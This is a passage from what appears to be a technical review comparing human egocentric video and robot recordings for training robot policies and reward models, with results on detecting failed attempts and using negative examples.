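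Amirian and colleagues, who have a stake in the question because they built HubEgo-100K for variety, cite a similar result from robot recordings. Policies trained in more environments and with more objects performed better in new conditions, while adding demonstrations in each environment brought diminishing returns.

### Human video against robot video

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 hours of egocentric video with 5,000 hours of robot recordings. The researchers trained the same model on each, then gave both versions 100 robot demonstrations of each of 15 tasks. The model predicts upcoming video frames and the robot's movements. Its score was its error on the movements, so lower is better.

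| Initial training | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot video | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

The two large collections gave similar results on familiar tasks, but the error on new tasks was about 20% lower with human video. Even 100 hours of human video did better on new tasks than 5,000 hours of robot video. The error fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the hours. Calculated from only the two endpoints, the drop in error on new tasks was about 0.0005 for each doubling of human video.

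The 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 recorded movements, while the 100 hours of robot video contained about 8,000, because robots move slowly and often wait. Ma, Bi and colleagues also chose the human footage for its variety and kept the tested tasks out of the robot recordings. They describe no similar exclusion for the human video, so it may include people doing some of the 25 "new" tasks. The comparison can help a developer decide what to collect, but it doesn't show that a human demonstration is better than a robot demonstration of the same task.

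The paper's abstract reports larger gains, with error "24% lower" and success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher. These gains are relative to a model trained on neither collection, not the one trained on robot video. In the physical trials, the model trained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, against 40% and 0% without that training. The paper reports no physical trials of the model trained on robot video.

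### More hours or more tasks

In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate several properties that a count of hours combines. They began with human demonstrations matched to the robot's task. A robot that had learned from 300 robot demonstrations of putting objects in a basket succeeded 60% of the time with familiar objects, 10% with new objects and 0% in new surroundings. Adding human demonstrations with new objects raised success on new objects from 10% to 60%. Adding human demonstrations in new surroundings raised success there from 0% to 20%. The reported rates on this task are all multiples of ten percentage points, which suggests few trials, but the 50-point gain with new objects is large.

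The researchers cut the number of robot demonstrations for folding cloth. With 100 robot demonstrations, adding 500 matched human demonstrations gave success rates of 60% to 80%. With only 20, the same human demonstrations were no longer enough. When the model had first trained on many other tasks, mostly from human video, success with 20 robot demonstrations rose to between 60% and 80%.

The next experiment expanded the human video in two ways. One version kept the 500 most common tasks and increased the footage from 1,000 to 4,000 hours. The other added rarer tasks, raising the total from 500 to 6,000, and increased the footage in proportion, to 12,000 hours. On a simulated benchmark, the first version raised the score for handling new conditions from 5.0 to 7.8, and the second raised it to 7.0. Both raised the score for long tasks from 12.0 to 16.2. But adding rare tasks lowered the score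 for precise work, and at equal hours, training on only the common tasks gave better results on several measures.

Sun and colleagues advise covering common behaviour thoroughly before collecting many rare tasks. The experiment supports this for a fixed amount of computing, since every version trained for the same number of steps. With 12 times as much footage, the model trained on each hour about a twelfth as often, so longer training might have recovered some of the lost precision.

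*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), by a team at the company JD, also reports that robot scores keep rising with more egocentric video, drawn from a pool of over 53,000 hours. It varies the amount of video but not its content. It also warns that simply combining human, simulated and robot data can make a model worse, because the sources record actions in incompatible ways.

### Variety and alignment

The 2026 studies agree that varied human video can help a robot in conditions that its own demonstrations don't cover. They also agree that some of the training data has to match the robot's work, showing the same task done in a similar way. EgoVerse found a clear gain only when it used both varied and matched human video. Ego4WAM's robot needed broad training, matched human demonstrations and at least a few robot demonstrations. HumanScale used no matched human video, but its 1,500 robot demonstrations supplied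 the matched data.

Some of the benefit of alignment comes from coverage. Ego4WAM's matched videos helped most when they showed the robot's test conditions. A developer who knows where the robot will work may therefore gain more from a hundred demonstrations recorded there than from thousands of hours recorded elsewhere. If the location is unknown, varied footage is the better choice, and EgoVerse's results suggest adding new rooms before adding more footage of the same rooms.

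### Which findings should apply to rewards

Varied rooms and objects should also help reward learning, because a reward model has to locate a drawer, for example, before it can estimate how far open it is. VIP uses distances in its encoder's embedding space as the reward, so if the encoder represents a new kitchen poorly, the robot receives inaccurate rewards. For the same reason, a million nearly identical frames are probably as wasteful in reward learning as in other training.

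Ego4WAM also tested video without records of hand movement, which is what most of these reward models learn from. Training the model to predict what would happen next in 15,000 hours of such video raised its average benchmark score from 6.4 to 14.1. The footage evidently contains useful information about how objects move, but a model can learn to predict that a tilted cup will spill without learning that spilling is bad.

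The finding on alignment should apply only partly to reward models, since they don't have to carry out the movements they see. If the goal is a photograph of a packed grocery bag, it matters little whether the robot opened the bag with one gripper or two. It matters more for a model that scores every frame by t/T, which may never have seen a bag propped open with one hand and could give that stage a low score. Developers should also be cautious about reward models trained only on human video, such as VIP, because all three 2026 studies combined human video with robot data.

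The ranking of human and robot video may not hold for reward models. HumanScale measured how well models predicted movements, and its human footage contained far more movements per hour than its robot footage. Robot video might help a reward model more because it shows the grippers whose actions the model will have to score.

Advice about which recordings to discard is the least likely to transfer from training policies to training reward models. A policy copies its examples, so a recording of someone fumbling a cup can teach it to fumble. The JoyAI-RA team compares similar recordings and removes the lower-quality ones, based partly on jerky movement and sudden spikes. This is sensible for a policy, but it probably removes many mistakes that a reward model could learn to score low.

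Policy tests would not reveal that loss, because two collections could produce equally good policies but very different rewards. A policy that works well mostly encounters scenes like those in its demonstrations. A robot that learns by practice also spills and drops things, and the reward model has to score those scenes too.

### The missing reward experiment

A direct test would train one reward method on several collections of equal size and score each model on the same new attempts. EgoVerse's fixed budgets are a good template. The sizes below are illustrative.

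| Training set | Activities | Homes | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The tested tasks | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |
| B | The tested tasks | 200 | 10,000 | 0 |
| C | Other household tasks | 200 | 10,000 | 0 |
| D | The tested tasks | 200 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| E | The tested tasks | 200 | 8,000 | 0 |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of more homes, and comparing B with C would show the effect of the activities. Set E is deliberately smaller, so that comparing it with D would show the benefit of adding failures. Comparing D with B would show whether 2,000 failures help more than 2,000 extra successes. The sets should have similar numbers of frames as well as attempts, because equal hours of data in HumanScale contained very different numbers of movements.

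Labeling frames by t/T would score the failures in set D as successes. Researchers should therefore train on D twice, once with t/T labels and once with final scores from people who watched the outcome, to separate the value of the footage from the value of the labels.

The test attempts should come from people, homes and robots that appear in none of the training sets. The simplest measure uses pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, of equal length and in similar surroundings. A model is right if it scores the successful ending higher. A model that only counted frames would score both endings the same, so it could do no better than guessing. Corrected mistakes, poor results and abandoned tasks need separate tests, since a single average could hide that a model handles only one of them well.

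Small tests would miss useful differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two models that are right with probability p, at the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

7.84 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

independent pairs. If the models are right about 75% of the time, detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,200 pairs. Fewer may be enough when both models score the same pairs. Researchers should also repeat the training from different random starting points, in case the collections differ no more than two runs on the same one.

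The contrast between R3M and VIP is a reason to repeat the experiment with a second reward method. A robot should then practise with the resulting rewards, because a model can rank finished attempts correctly and still give poor guidance during an attempt. Dasari and colleagues' results are a reason to run at least some of this practice on a physical robot.

ROBOMETER (Liang et al.) already makes part of this comparison. It found that EPIC-KITCHENS helped a reward model judge robots and EgoDex did not. But the two collections differ in their activities, rooms and filming methods, so the result can't show which difference mattered.

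Researchers could use CaptainCook4D, the cooking collection with both normal and deliberately flawed recordings, for a small trial of how outcomes in the training recordings affect a model. They could train one model on normal recordings from seven of the eight participants and another on an equally large mixture of normal and flawed ones, then test both on the eighth participant's recordings, repeating this with each participant held out in turn. With so few people, the trial could detect only a large effect, and most of the errors in the recordings would be ones the cooks had planned.

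## Tests of finished reward models on flawed attempts

Several teams have tested finished reward models on attempts that went wrong. Robots made nearly all of these attempts, and most of the models learned from robot video too. Only one of the tests used rewards learned entirely from videos of people.

### People's rankings and the models' rankings

RoboArena is a shared scheme for testing robot policies at several sites. An evaluator makes up an instruction, such as "Pick up the red paper", and a robot attempts it under several policies, each time from a similar starting position. The evaluator, who doesn't know which policy is which, scores each attempt from 0 (failure) to 100 (success) and explains in writing why one of two representative attempts was better.

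Tian and colleagues used these scores to test three reward models on 723 tasks, with two to six attempts at each. ReWiND learned from expert robot demonstrations with t/T labels, plus altered copies as negative examples. GVL, the method that shuffles a video's frames, used GPT-5 without further training. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress, and it also receives a picture of the finished task.

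For each attempt, the researchers added up a model's scores over all the frames. Then, for every pair of attempts that the evaluator had scored differently, they checked whether the model's totals put the two in the same order as the evaluator had. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

The models did best on the 427 tasks that involved picking up and placing objects, where they ordered 72% to 77% of the pairs correctly. Accuracy was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

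The tool category has only 47 tasks. With one pair per task, the standard error would be about 0.07, and 0.62 would be less than two standard errors above chance. Some tasks supplied more pairs, but pairs from the same task are not independent. The decline from simple to complex tasks is fairly convincing because it appears in all three models, but these data aren't enough to tell which model is best with tools.

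In one recording, the instruction was to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate. The robot spilled some of the nuts outside the plate, but the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising from frame to frame. In another, filmed on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to put a lid on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high scores, even though the instruction had ruled out the collision.

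Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically score attempts too high. The evidence for this comes from the individual recordings. The accuracy figures alone can't establish it, because a model that scored every attempt too low could make the same ranking errors.

Adding up the scores may also explain some of the errors. The researchers prompted GPT-5 to judge each frame independently, so a collision might lower the scores only while it was visible. If 3 of 30 frames dropped from 50 to 0 and the rest averaged 50, the total would fall by only 10%. Longer recordings would also get higher totals unless the researchers used the same number of frames from each.

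None of these tests used a reward learned mainly from videos of people. ReWiND learned from robot video, GVL relied on general pretraining, and Dopamine combined general pretraining with rule-based progress labels. The result therefore applies to VIP or PROGRESSOR only by analogy. The analogy is closest for ReWiND, which also relies on time and on successful demonstrations. A reward learned from videos of people has a further difficulty, because it must score a gripper after training only on hands.

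### Human-video rewards on a real robot

Verghese and Atkeson provide more direct evidence by comparing their motion-prediction reward with VIP. Both learned from egocentric video that mostly shows people succeeding.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot began with a policy copied from 20 demonstrations and practised opening a cabinet or a microwave for 300,000 steps. The researchers repeated this eight times with each reward. On the cabinet, both learned rewards did about as well as a handwritten one that used object positions and angles from the simulator. On the microwave, the motion-prediction reward again did about as well as the handwritten one, but VIP did clearly worse. The published curves show the best policy found so far in each run, so they can't show any decline during practice.

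On the real robot, practising with VIP did lead to a decline. The robot started from ten demonstrations of each task and then made 100 practice attempts.

| Task | Success before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Folding a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wiping coffee grounds off a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

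The figures after practice are averages over three runs, with 20 test attempts per run. The microwave results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points for VIP and 21 for motion prediction. Even so, the gap between the two rewards on that task is about 2.4 standard errors, and it is clearer on the other tasks. The improvement in wiping is less certain because the starting success rate of 40% comes from only 20 attempts.

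In one failed attempt, the robot missed the microwave's handle but pulled back anyway. The motion-prediction reward was zero because the microwave hadn't moved. VIP gave the attempt some positive reward, and the value function that the robot learned from VIP didn't register the point of failure. In the cloth task, VIP's goal image showed the gripper above two stacked corners. In one run, the robot learned to skip picking up the first corner, move straight to the opposite one and stop there. Its arm was in the right place, but the cloth was still flat.

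Verghese and Atkeson suggest that a shortage of failures in human video makes it harder to detect failed attempts with rewards based on temporal distance. But their own reward was trained on the same kind of footage and gave the correct result when the handle was missed. A lack of failures therefore can't fully explain VIP's errors, and the parts of the image a reward uses evidently matter too.

The comparison changes several things at once. VIP is a single model for many tasks, while the researchers trained a separate motion predictor for each task, which took 12 to 48 hours on two graphics processors. They also used software to mark the relevant object in each frame, and without it the motion-prediction reward was noisier and the simulated robot learned more slowly. VIP might have done better with similar help.

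The motion-prediction reward has weaknesses that these tasks don't expose. For each tracked point, it calculates

max(cos θ, 0),

where θ is the angle between the predicted and observed movements. The cosine depends on direction but not on distance, so a door yanked open can earn as much per step as one opened gently. A version that also compared speeds could penalise the yank. A door swinging the wrong way gets zero, the same as a door that stays still. Only points on the relevant object count, so the robot loses nothing if the door knocks over a glass.

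Early versions also discouraged the robot from finishing, because completing the task ended the attempt and stopped the positive rewards. The robot kept handling the object instead. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from each reward, which made the reward for each extra step negative unless the motion matched perfectly.

They also tried RoboReward, which learned from robot recordings, on the simulated microwave task. The robot did better with it than with a success-only reward, but worse than with any of the step-by-step rewards, including VIP. RoboReward gives each whole attempt a single score from 1 to 5, so the result may depend more on how often the robot got feedback than on whether the reward model learned from human or robot video.

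### Test tasks that people often film

The simulated experiment is a best case because it used the microwave and cabinet tasks, which are both common in Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. The reward still had to work in a new setting, since the robot, doors and camera positions all differed from those in the training clips. But the experiment didn't vary the number of clips, so it can't show whether the reward would work with 50 or even five examples of a task.

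A task with no matching clips can't have its own motion predictor. VIP would still produce a score for such a task, but there would be little reason to trust it.

Opening doors is also an easy test of whether a reward detects failure, because a missed handle leaves the door looking as it did at the start. A harder test would include an attempt that moves the right object in the right direction but ends badly, such as pulling out a drawer until it falls on the floor. Researchers could also compare results on tasks with about 10, 100 and 1,000 training clips.

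General-purpose reward models have a more direct overlap problem, because developers may train them on recordings that are also used in a test. ROBOMETER's training data includes 12,379 recordings from RoboArena, so anyone repeating Tian and colleagues' ranking test with ROBOMETER would first have to remove the shared attempts. Liang and colleagues collected new recordings at three institutions for their own test. They report 976 recordings, including some of human hands, but their table lists only 571, all of robots.

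### Examples of failure in the prompt

GVL can use examples in its prompt without retraining, so it is convenient for testing the effect of negative examples. Tian and colleagues gave it three kinds of help, each added to the one before.

A language model first condensed the evaluators' comments on each task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not letting go. These descriptions made little or no difference to accuracy.

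Adding images from recordings of these failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up or pushing objects. Failures in those tasks tend to be obvious, as when the robot grasps the wrong object. The images didn't help with tool use, where a failed attempt can look nearly right.

Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use. In one recording, the robot dropped a wiper at around frame 20, and GVL's scores fell sharply at that point only when the prompt included these dense scores. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 8% and 10% are percentage points or relative gains. If they are relative, a 10% gain would raise an accuracy of 0.60 to only 0.66.

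GVL, not a person, produced the dense scores. The researchers ran it ten times on each pair of attempts and kept a set of scores that ranked the two attempts in the same order as the evaluator. They used the worse attempt's scores as the example.

The measured gains may be too high because the examples came from the tasks in the test. Tian and colleagues excluded the recording that supplied Dopamine's goal image but don't describe doing the same for GVL's examples. If a task had only two attempts, the example could be one of the two being ranked. Even if the examples were excluded, the experiment would show the benefit of having earlier failures at the same task, which a robot starting a new task doesn't have.

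### Reversed clips

ReWiND makes negative examples from successful recordings. For example, a drawer-opening video might play forwards to the 60% mark and then backwards to 30%, with the progress labels rising and falling to match. Such clips take almost no effort to make, and a model can learn from them that progress can be undone.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that reversed clips, like shuffled ones, can't show a kind of failure that the original recording lacks. Wang and colleagues raise the related objection that reversed video can be physically implausible.

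The published comparisons covered here don't isolate the effect of the reversed clips. Liang and colleagues trained ReWiND on ROBOMETER's data and measured how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing averages 0. ReWiND scored 0.01.

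This poor result probably has much more to do with ReWiND's network, which is small and isn't built on a pretrained vision-language model, than with the reversed clips. On simulated tasks, a larger version of the network scored −0.14 even with ROBOMETER's training objectives and recordings of real failures.

### Comparisons between attempts

ROBOMETER learns from pairs of videos. It predicts how much progress the first video shows and which of the two better carries out the instruction. Each video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

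Some training pairs contrast a success with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task. Others contrast the requested task with a different one, which gets a progress label of 0. The rest contrast a normal clip with a partly reversed one. A failed attempt can be used in these comparisons without progress labels, as long as it is known to have failed.

Liang and colleagues trained the model with and without these additions. The score gap in the table is the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures on the newly collected attempts.

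| Training | τ, simulated tasks | τ, new attempts | Score gap, new attempts | VOC, new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Comparisons added, without failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Failed attempts also added | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

If there are no ties, the rise in τ from 0.31 to 0.64 means the share of correctly ordered pairs increased from about 66% to 82%. VOC, which measures the order of scores within successful videos, hardly changed. A developer who checked only VOC would have seen no benefit from adding failures.

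On the new attempts, about 70% of the improvement in τ came from comparisons that used no failed attempts. In simulation, the share was about 38%. Wrong-task and reversed clips can therefore be quite useful, but recorded failures improve τ further. The simulated experiment may overstate how much the failures help, because adding 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes also more than doubled the data. Even the full model separated successes from failures by an average of only 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

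Recordings of failures don't help every model equally. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned ROBOMETER on about 11,000 robot recordings from a collection of failures and corrections, and its τ on that collection rose from 0.44 to 0.80. They also fine-tuned the vision-language model underlying ROBOMETER, without ROBOMETER's earlier training, and its τ reached only 0.10, although its VOC was 0.73.

In a separate test, ROBOMETER had to detect the 70 failures among 100 new attempts at seven tasks. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped early. ROBOMETER's average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. ROBOMETER did worst on folding a towel, at 0.58.

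ROBOMETER also helped a real robot learn a single-stage task. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% when it used RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. This experiment compared two complete models, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from training on failures. ROBOMETER's training data includes human video from EPIC-KITCHENS, but the failed attempts in it came from robots.

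### Marking the moment of failure

Wang and colleagues give their progress model, REMORA, progress labels that decrease during each marked error in the ReSTEP recordings. These labels show when an attempt went wrong, which a comparison of two attempts does not. REMORA also keeps a memory of earlier images. It estimates the probability of each of 201 progress levels, then selects the probability peak closest to its previous estimate.

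REMORA's average error was 1.1 percentage points on parcel handling and 3.3 on bottle scanning. SARM, an earlier progress model, had errors of 1.8 and 3.5 points. On bottle scanning, SARM ordered a recording's frames by progress slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against REMORA's 0.959.

These results don't show whether the falling labels helped, because SARM used them too and the researchers trained no version without them. The test sets also contain few mistakes, which appear in one of the 196 parcel recordings and 25 of the 120 bottle recordings. Mistakes take up only about 3% of the labelled bottle footage, so if a model were wrong by an extra ten points throughout them, its average error would rise by only about 0.3 points. Separate results for the recordings with mistakes would be more informative.

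In the experiment, REMORA's accuracy depended on how it chose its estimate. Using the median of the probabilities instead of the nearest peak raised the error on bottle scanning from 3.3 to 6.0 points. On parcel handling, where mistakes were rare, the median did slightly better. This fits the idea that mistakes make progress more ambiguous, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

Nie and colleagues use less demanding labels in Event2Reward. They first train the model on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human manipulation videos. Annotators then mark where progress stalls, drops or recovers in robot recordings. When a cup slips from the gripper, annotators only have to judge that this moment should score lower than the moments before the slip and after the recovery, not what fraction of the task is complete.

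For such a moment, the training penalty is

max(0, p − min(a, r) + m)²,

where p is the predicted progress at that moment, a is the prediction before the setback, r is the prediction after the recovery and m is a margin. If a is 0.60, r is 0.55 and m is 0.10, the model receives a penalty whenever it scores the dropped cup above 0.45. Time-derived labels from ordinary successful demonstrations still set the overall scale.

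A controlled experiment on four simulated tasks tested the effect of the labels separately from that of the footage. All versions started from the same model, trained on successful attempts with labels derived from time. Two versions then trained on the same additional recordings, one learning which whole attempts were better and the other learning from the marked events. The outcome measure was the robot's average success over its practice.

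| Labels used in further training | Average success during practice |
|---|---|
| Time-derived labels only | 19.6% |
| Time-derived labels and comparisons between attempts | 19.4% |
| Time-derived labels and marked events | 36.7% |

When the researchers kept the event recordings in the mix but switched off the event penalty, the result was 19.1%, so the gain came from the event labels and not just from a different mix of recordings.

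This seems to conflict with the benefits of comparisons in ROBOMETER. The conflict may be partly because Liang and colleagues' ranking test uses final scores, whereas a robot in practice learns from changes in score between images. A model can rank two finished attempts correctly without lowering its score at the moment a cup slips. But Liang and colleagues also found that comparisons with failures helped a robot learn two simulated tasks faster, so the disagreement remains partly unexplained. Both experiments cover few tasks.

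Event labels didn't make the model reliable either. On held-out recordings in which the robot had setbacks and never recovered, the version with event labels satisfied 54% of the required comparisons, compared with 42% for the version with time-derived labels alone. A version trained further on events alone reached 59%, but its scores within a recording varied by an average of only 0.002, leaving the robot almost no reward signal.

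### What negative examples cost

Tian and colleagues report that the main cost for robots is producing the attempts. They suggest keeping the failures that already occur in testing and routine use.

Failures are easier to produce in simulation than in the real world. Liang and colleagues made failures in one simulated collection by replaying successful attempts with random noise added to the movements. About 140,000 of ROBOMETER's training recordings, or 13%, come from collections that include failures or attempts of mixed quality. Around 73% of these recordings are simulated, so the total is a poor guide to how many real failures a developer could collect.

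Labels also vary in how much work they take. Comparing attempts requires only their outcomes, while Wang and colleagues needed labels for the start and end of every task stage and error. In their real-robot experiments, Nie and colleagues adapted Event2Reward with five successful and five flawed attempts per task. Marking the events in the five flawed attempts took a person about a minute. After 30 minutes of practice on three precise insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, the robot succeeded 60.0% of the time on average with Event2Reward and 37.8% with ROBOMETER adapted to the same ten recordings.

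For the larger collection, people inspected about 100,000 raw robot recordings and, without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, labelled the ones they kept. On 8,146 recordings from RoboArena, the person and the model agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time.

Training on this larger collection added little to final success. When the model had an average of 20 recordings of each task for adaptation, the success rate on ten simulated tasks was 72.2% with the larger collection and 70.1% without it. With four recordings per task, the rates were 67.0% and 64.5%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. A developer who already knows the task may therefore do better to collect a few failed attempts at it first.

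The event labels don't require a robot in the video. Researchers could, for example, apply them to the human cooking errors in CaptainCook4D and test whether the labels help a reward model judge a robot's mistakes.

### Other explanations for the models' errors

Tian and colleagues argue for collecting more failures and consider several objections, including that vision-language models have already seen accidents and mistakes in their pretraining data. They reply that such examples are a poor substitute for robot failures labelled according to human preferences. In their experiment, images and dense scores made a difference, but descriptions of failure made almost none.

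However, the way they produced the dense scores gives the objection some support. GVL generated the scores, and human preferences only determined which set to keep. GPT-5 must therefore have been able to produce a correct ordering at least some of the time without seeing a labelled failure. Part of the problem may be that the model uses its existing knowledge inconsistently. A modest number of human judgements might help make it more consistent, even without a large collection of failures.

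Another possible cause is that cameras don't record force, touch, sound or temperature. Tian and colleagues answer that people can judge these attempts accurately without force or touch readings. This is convincing for spilled nuts, which are plainly visible, but less so for a cup held too tightly. An evaluator near the robot may also have heard or seen things that the recording missed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that ROBOMETER can't detect a weak grasp until it has a visible effect. More human video wouldn't solve this, because ordinary head cameras don't measure grip force either.

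Some researchers would prefer reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, so that a robot could be cautious about uncertain scores. Tian and colleagues object that successes alone can't show how often a model accepts failures. Suppose a developer sets a threshold that 95% of known successes pass. The share of failures that also pass could be 5% or 80%, and testing more successes wouldn't show which.

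Uncertainty could still help a robot avoid unfamiliar scenes. In Liang and colleagues' failure-detection test, a method based on the robot policy's uncertainty had an average F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ROBOMETER. This is only indirect evidence about uncertainty in reward models, because the method used the policy's uncertainty.

Developers could also write rules that software can check, such as "keep the cup upright until it reaches the table". These rules make the intended behaviour explicit and are easier to correct than a learned score. Tian and colleagues acknowledge these advantages but note that rules have been hard to extend to the full range of everyday situations. They see written rules and learned rewards as complementary.

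A rule would also leave part of the learning problem unsolved if the reward works from camera images. Software would have to judge from the picture whether a cup is upright, and a detector trained only on successful carries may have had no tilted cups in its training data.
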